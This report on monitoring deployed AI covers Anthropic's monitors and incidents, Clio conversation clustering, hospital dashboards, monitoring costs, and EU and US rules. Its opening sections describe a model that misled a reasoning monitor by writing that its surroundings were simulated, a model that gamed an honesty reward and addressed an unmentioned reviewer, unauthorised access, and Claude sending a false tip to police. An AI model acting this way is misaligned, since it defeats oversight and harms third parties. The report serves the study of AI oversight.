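In July, Anthropic listed real-time monitoring of the test logs among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It later tried several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, catch this behavior reliably. The filters it ships with one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its programming product would have blocked two.

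Another new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, missed one of the three. In that case the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed. A monitor that also had a log of network connections might have been harder to mislead.

These results favour live monitoring, but Anthropic had built the blocking monitors in response to these incidents, and known incidents are easier to catch than new ones.

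In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Staff caught this quickly because they were already watching the model, and they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. No customer had used the model, so no complaint could have revealed the fault.

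Human reviewers can also mistake a monitor's correct flags for false alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes done this with flags on its training exercises, which left flawed exercises in use for longer than necessary. The company is now making it harder to dismiss a flag. Reviewers at the pharmacy could easily make the same mistake, because about 99% of the first judge's flags there are false.

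### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a tip form, and Claude filled it in as though it might know something about the case.

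The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, during an internal review of Claude's behavior. Anthropic stopped the automated test responsible and told the police on October 7, nine days after finding the tip and 81 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

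The police also had a record of the tip, but their website had marked it as spam, so it never reached the officers who vet tips. They found it only after Anthropic told them where to look. The spam filter prevented most of the harm, but it also removed the best chance that someone outside Anthropic would notice. Anthropic had the evidence for 72 days without knowing it, and the police had it for 81 days.

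Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip among cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, worked around access restrictions or exploited basic software flaws. The company judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the unauthorised access. That may be why its search of 481 million transcripts, which it had reported on September 9, did not find the tip. The search may also not have included that test.

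| Incident | Happened | Found | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth case of unauthorised access | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Collecting records for METR |
| Earliest of the first three cases | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | About 3 to 4 months | OpenAI's announcement |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 72 days | An internal review |

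Stored records therefore help only if someone searches them in time. If the pharmacy chain kept every conversation but took 72 days to look, the faulty edit would cause 2,880 extra unsafe conversations before anyone knew. With the records, the chain could still warn some customers, but many would have finished the tablets by then.

Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. According to The Straits Times, it has turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

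### Finding misuse by grouping conversations

Searches like these look for something specific. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find problems nobody had thought to look for. Clio reads a large number of conversations and describes the patterns in them, in four main steps:

1. **Summarise.** A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
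2. **Group.** Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the conversations into groups whose numbers lie close together.
3. **Describe.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories, so that staff can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.
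4. **Hide small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts, because a description of it might identify someone. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information.

To test the grouping, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations, one day's traffic at the pharmacy, cost about $49.

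The 94% figure is for topics, and a harmful answer can be on the same topic as a safe one. That accuracy is also too low for finding rare faults. If Clio miscategorized 6% of the pharmacy's conversations, it would get 6,000 wrong a day, 120 times the number of unsafe conversations after the edit. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a kind of behavior is absent.

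Clio is much better at finding many accounts that do the same thing. It revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write keywords for search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules when read alone, but together they showed coordinated abuse. Clio also helped staff find many accounts using an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude without permission. Staff investigated each case before removing the accounts, since Anthropic did not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

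Clio found this misuse in real conversations rather than in tests, and complaints would probably not have revealed it. The people running the accounts had no reason to report themselves, and nobody else could see the conversations. The descriptions of these cases don't include how long the abuse had gone on, so the detection delay can't be calculated from them.

Anthropic also removed some of Clio's privacy protections for the safety searches. It switched off the final privacy check and the rule that hides small groups, and it kept the link to individual accounts so that staff could act on what they found. Only a small number of authorised employees could see the results.

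Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's other safety software. They had a model score how worrying each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average score for each group with how often the ordinary classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The disagreements were more useful:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, probably because a CV is full of personal details. They also flagged players of Dungeons & Dragons discussing how much damage a monster can do.
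- They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it. In a group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31%.

This comparison can show where a judge goes wrong without people having to read thousands of conversations. But the researchers treated the model's scores as ground truth, so it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

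A deployer can't assume its provider is doing this on its behalf. The paper's results exclude business customers, although Anthropic also ran Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations. If the pharmacy had built its chatbot on Claude in 2024, Anthropic might or might not have run Clio on its conversations.

Researchers have since questioned how well Clio, now two years old, protects privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. As an example of a group small enough to hide, it gives one with fewer than 50 conversations. The pharmacy's 50 unsafe conversations a day would only just be enough to be shown under that limit.

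Anthropic has also added monitoring that checks individual actions, which Clio was not designed to do. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its staff's use of AI agents. In high-risk tests, it had installed a classifier that stops a dangerous action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Dashboards in hospitals

Hospitals use AI to predict which patients will get worse and to look for disease in scans. When the software fails a patient, the patient usually doesn't know it was involved, so hospitals can't expect many complaints. Hospitals have long experience of a similar problem with medicines. Rarer side effects may appear only after a medicine is approved and many more people take it. Doctors call finding and preventing these effects pharmacovigilance. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*,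 Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the same work on healthcare algorithms.

Embi is also one of the designers of VAMOS, a dashboard for all the AI models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*. They held nine design sessions with clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts, who helped create early prototypes. They then built a working version, interviewed eight people about it, and had specialists from several fields check it for design problems.

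The dashboard displays charts of the models' performance, expandable summaries, and a separate page for each model. Its layout has to suit both a hospital leader, who may only want to know which models need attention, and the engineer responsible for one of them, who needs to see when its performance began to fall and for which patients.

The designers found it hard to support teams spread across a health system, who have to follow a problem together and agree on a response. The pharmacy has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since its pharmacist and engineer must both act on the same alarm. Salwei and colleagues studied what people need from a dashboard, but they didn't test whether VAMOS catches failing models before staff would have noticed them.

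*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* comes a little closer to such a test. The researchers set up live monitoring of radiology AI at two British National Health Service sites. Each site processed its own data, so patients' details stayed there, but staff could still compare the AI's behavior across both sites. The system ran as intended, and the researchers hope it will prompt a review before a fault harms patients. Because the clinical environments were simulated, the study is evidence that hospitals can run such monitoring, but it doesn't show how much harm the monitoring would prevent.

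### When the right answer arrives late

FAMOS tracks the data going into the AI, the results coming out, and how often radiologists agree with those results. These are proxies for whether the AI was right, which the hospital can't measure directly in time.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. If it breaks on March 1, the hospital won't have complete results for that day's patients until March 31. The wait can be far longer for an AI that reads scans, because a missed cancer may not cause symptoms for a year or more.

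Checking early gives a misleading answer. On March 11, the hospital knows which patients have come back, but not whether any of the others will. If it counted only the patients whose outcomes it knew, all of them would be readmissions, and a useless model that predicted "will return" for everybody would score 100%.

Proxies are available immediately but are harder to interpret. If incoming scans suddenly look different, the hospital may have bought a new scanner that the AI handles well. If the AI's agreement with radiologists rises from 90% to 97% over a year, the AI may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking its work carefully, which researchers call automation bias. FAMOS tracks agreement to detect automation bias, but someone still has to look at the scans to find out which explanation is right.

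### When warnings change the outcome

A medical model's warnings can also distort the evidence about whether it works. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model warns doctors about 80 of them and another 100 patients who would not develop it. Doctors treat everyone the model warns about, which prevents half of the 80 cases.

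| | If doctors ignored the warnings | If they act and prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Those the model had warned about | 80 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Warnings followed by sepsis | 80 of 180 (44%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |

The model is the same in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because the warnings helped prevent some cases. If the doctors became better at treating these patients and prevented three-quarters of the 80 cases, apparent sensitivity would fall to 50%. A dashboard that showed only this number would raise an alarm even though care had improved. Retraining the model on these records could do real damage, because it would teach the model that patients who look like the 40 successes are not at risk.

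Monitoring can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. A warning may lead doctors to order more tests, which find more disease, including mild cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording a new model's predictions for a few weeks without showing them to anyone, which gives a baseline that the warnings haven't affected. This works only before launch. After that, withholding the warnings for a random group of patients would be the cleanest check, but few hospitals would want to do that with a model they believe saves lives. A more acceptable option is to record what the doctors did after each warning and have clinicians review a sample of cases. They can judge whether a treated patient had been in danger, although they will sometimes disagree.

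The pharmacy's chatbot is easier to monitor in this respect than the hospital's model, because a pharmacist can judge an answer from its text without knowing what the customer did next. The hospital's model gives only a probability, and nobody can tell from a single "12% risk of sepsis" whether it was right.

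## Who pays for monitoring, and does any law require it?

The company that runs an AI system usually pays to monitor it, and few laws require monitoring. The computing is fairly cheap, and most of the money goes to the people who set up the monitoring and check the results.

### The pharmacy's bill

The prices below are assumptions, because real ones change often. A judge that reads 100,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each processes 200 million tokens a day. If a small model costs $0.25 per million tokens and a large one $5, the daily cost is

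small model: 200 × $0.25 = $50
large model: 200 × $5 = $1,000

or about $18,000 and $365,000 a year. The lower figure is close to the $49 that a run of Anthropic's Clio on 100,000 conversations cost in 2024. The judge also has to read its own instructions each time and write a verdict. Instructions of 1,000 tokens would add half as much again, unless the provider charges less for repeated text.

A pharmacist needs about five minutes to check a flagged conversation, including one minute to read it and the rest to look up the medicines and write down a decision. If an hour of the pharmacist's time costs $60, each flag costs about $5 to check.

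| Flags from | Flags a day | Hours a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1,009 | 84 | $1.84 million |
| Second judge that repeats half of the false flags | 508 | 42 | $927,000 |
| Independent second judge | 18 | 1.5 | $33,000 |

Even the large model would cost about $10 a day as the second judge, because it would read only the 1,009 flagged conversations. A second judge can save more than 80 hours of pharmacist work a day, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The company should therefore pay for a better second judge before it hires more reviewers.

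Storage adds little to the cost of monitoring. If a full trace takes 80 kilobytes, a year's traces fill about 2.9 terabytes, which costs about $700 a year to store at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A supplier that makes the traces searchable might charge many times as much.

Set-up costs far more. If engineers and pharmacists spend 1,000 hours writing the rules, connecting the logs and labelling the first conversations, at an average of $80 an hour, the total is $80,000. The company might need the same number of hours every year to keep the rules and software up to date.

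### A team of five and a large company

The next table compares the pharmacy's yearly running costs with those of a smaller and a larger company that use the same two judges. The costs include a weekly audit of 300 unflagged conversations, and the larger company is assumed to need ten times as much upkeep.

| | Team of five | Pharmacy chain | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
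| Two judges | $220 | $22,000 | $2.2 million |
| Checking flags | $330 | $33,000 | $3.3 million |
| Weekly audit | $15,600 | $15,600 | $15,600 |
| Storage | $7 | $700 | $70,000 |
| Upkeep | $80,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Total | $96,000 | $151,000 | $6.4 million |
| Cost per conversation | 26 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.2 cents |

The small team pays about 65 times as much per conversation as the pharmacy, almost all of it for upkeep and the audit. Upkeep alone would take about a ninth of the five people's working hours, and set-up would double that in the first year. This fits the developer surveys, in which more people complained about a lack of staff than a lack of money.

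A sensible team of five would build something simpler. The large model could read all 1,000 conversations for $10 a day, and the team could check every flag by hand. At 99% specificity, the model would raise about ten flags a day, which would take 50 minutes to check, and the whole system would cost about $22,000 a year. But the team would still have trouble noticing a rise in unsafe conversations. At the pharmacy's rates, it would have one every ten days normally and one every two days after a faulty edit, so it might need weeks to be sure that anything had changed, though fewer people would get bad advice in the meantime.

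Agents cost more to monitor because their records are longer. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources. At the prices above, judging a 200,000-token task would cost 5 cents with the small model and $1 with the large one, 100 times as much as a chatbot conversation. Rao's team also cites researchers who expect a "monitorability tax", which means developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model so that they can still monitor their agents' behavior.

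### Why a company might not want to pay

At 0.4 cents a conversation, the pharmacy chain can probably afford monitoring, but it may see little reason to buy it. One participant in NIST's workshops said that suppliers won't build monitoring until customers want it, because customers otherwise have no reason to pay for it. Shoppers can't see whether a pharmacy monitors its chatbot, so monitoring gives a chain no obvious advantage over competitors that go without it.

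Participants also described a culture that rewards speed, even in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Internal rules can slow monitoring too. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

Managers who do pay for monitoring may pay for the wrong kind. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. The pharmacy would be doing this if it graphed response times because they were already in its logs. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. For example, if a manager's bonus depended on a low number of flags, the easiest way to get fewer flags would be to make the judge more lenient.

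Records of harm can also create legal risk. If the chain's log showed 300 flagged answers about blood thinners and nobody had acted on them, an injured customer's lawyer could use the log to argue that the company should have known. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, and Rao and colleagues cite a study that lists legal exposure among companies' reasons for not disclosing data. That study was about transparency rather than monitoring, so it doesn't show that companies avoid keeping logs for this reason. But a company without logs can't prove that its chatbot gave the right advice.

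### What late discovery costs

The pharmacy has to weigh the $151,000 a year against the harm that monitoring prevents. It would probably notice the faulty edit within two weeks from sorted complaints, and within about a day with two independent judges. The extra 13 days would allow 520 more unsafe conversations, so if the pharmacy has one such fault a year, monitoring costs about $290 per unsafe conversation prevented. That would be worth paying if, for example, one unsafe conversation in 500 led to a claim that cost the pharmacy $150,000, an average of $300 per conversation.

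This comparison depends heavily on the invented numbers. With two faults a year, the cost per prevented conversation halves. If complaints would have revealed the fault in three days, that cost rises to nearly $1,900.

The calculation also counts only what the company pays. A customer with a serious bleed loses wages and health whether or not she makes a claim. The company can therefore save money by not monitoring, even when monitoring would prevent losses to the company and its customers that together exceed its cost. This is the main economic argument for a legal duty to monitor. One of NIST's participants similarly said that AI makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people.

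Rao and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that what companies learn from monitoring improves their designs and tests, which speeds up innovation and adoption. They present no measurements, but some cases fit their argument. Anthropic turned off internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, so weak monitoring limited what its models could do. The pharmacy might likewise refuse to let its chatbot order prescriptions until staff could see every order.

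### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after sale. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, lists the uses covered by Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Annex I covers products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, when they need an assessment by an outside body.

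According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The data may come from deployers. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risks.

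The provider also needs a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. Article 72 doesn't list what the plan must contain, but the Commission has to publish guidance and a template by September 2, 2027. The European Union originally meant to make a template binding, but dropped that idea in 2026 so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the Act doesn't specify a method of analysis either. A good plan for the pharmacy would name the breaches to look for, the threshold for an alarm and the person who responds, but a much vaguer plan might also satisfy the law.

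The other duty is to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the rule, gives these final deadlines:

| Incident | Days after the company becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| A widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
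| A death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company that rolls back a faulty edit should therefore keep the old instructions and the traces.

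The reporting deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. The duty to monitor partly addresses this problem, but few safety breaches are serious incidents, so a company could have hundreds of breaches without having to report any.

### When the EU's duties start, and who escapes them

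In July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, the EU postponed them. Standards, official guidance and some national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the change:

| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

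The amendment postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, but it didn't mention the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which are in another chapter. Some online copies of the Act still show August 2026 for incident reports, while Latvijas Banka gives the new dates. The new dates make sense, because a duty on high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules that define those systems take effect.

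Several kinds of system fall partly or wholly outside these duties:

- **Systems that are not high-risk.** These include most ordinary customer-service chatbots.
- **Older systems.** A system already on the market before the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030.
- **Products under separate laws.** The amendment moved machinery into this group. The Commission has to add equivalent rules on monitoring and incidents to the machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.
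- **Medical devices, in part.** Their makers report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, since EU law on medical devices has its own system for reporting injuries.

The pharmacy's chatbot probably isn't high-risk either, because answering shoppers' questions about medicines isn't one of the listed uses. It could become high-risk if regulators treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Even then, a chatbot launched in 2026 would be exempt until the company changed its design significantly, and it isn't yet clear how large a change would count.

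If a system is built on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, a separate article of the Act requires that model's provider to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease some of the worry about legal exposure. The public still won't learn much from these reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that the reports required by the Act go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

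### What US rules require

The US has no general law like the AI Act, and its rules depend on who uses the AI and for what. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far mostly given advice on AI in medical devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Makers of all medical devices already have to report deaths and serious injuries.

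The FDA is still working out what monitoring should involve. It had earlier requested comments on which measurements to use and what should trigger a response (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). In August 2026 it asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and received more than 500 comments (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

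Federal agencies have firmer duties when they use AI themselves. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists continuous performance monitoring among the requirements, along with testing before use and a chance for humans to intervene. OMB gave agencies a year to document that they were following its minimum practices, and an agency must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

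The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies and small, short pilot projects that an agency's chief AI officer has approved. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, but has to review the waiver every year and report it to OMB. Under the memorandum, a veterans' hospital that let a chatbot approve repeat prescriptions would probably have to monitor it, but a private pharmacy that did the same would not.

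According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires companies to report AI incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same in 2027. Both laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and they cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha's team found no other AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU as of May 2026.

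### Does any of these rules require a dashboard?

None of these rules requires a live dashboard. The EU will require a written plan, reports of serious incidents, and a system for collecting and analysing data. The FDA's draft guidance recommends a plan, and the state laws require only reports. The federal memorandum comes closest, but an agency can monitor performance continuously without a live dashboard.

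The companies and agencies also do most of this monitoring themselves. One of NIST's participants asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. An outside inspector could check whether a plan exists and whether staff follow it, but would find it harder to judge whether the plan catches faults quickly enough.

A dashboard helps a company find problems sooner, but these rules largely don't require fast detection. The EU's deadlines limit how long a company may wait to report an incident after learning of it, but not how long it may take to find one. A provider that reviewed its records once a month might well satisfy Article 72. At the pharmacy, a fault that began just after one monthly review could cause about 1,200 extra unsafe conversations before the next.
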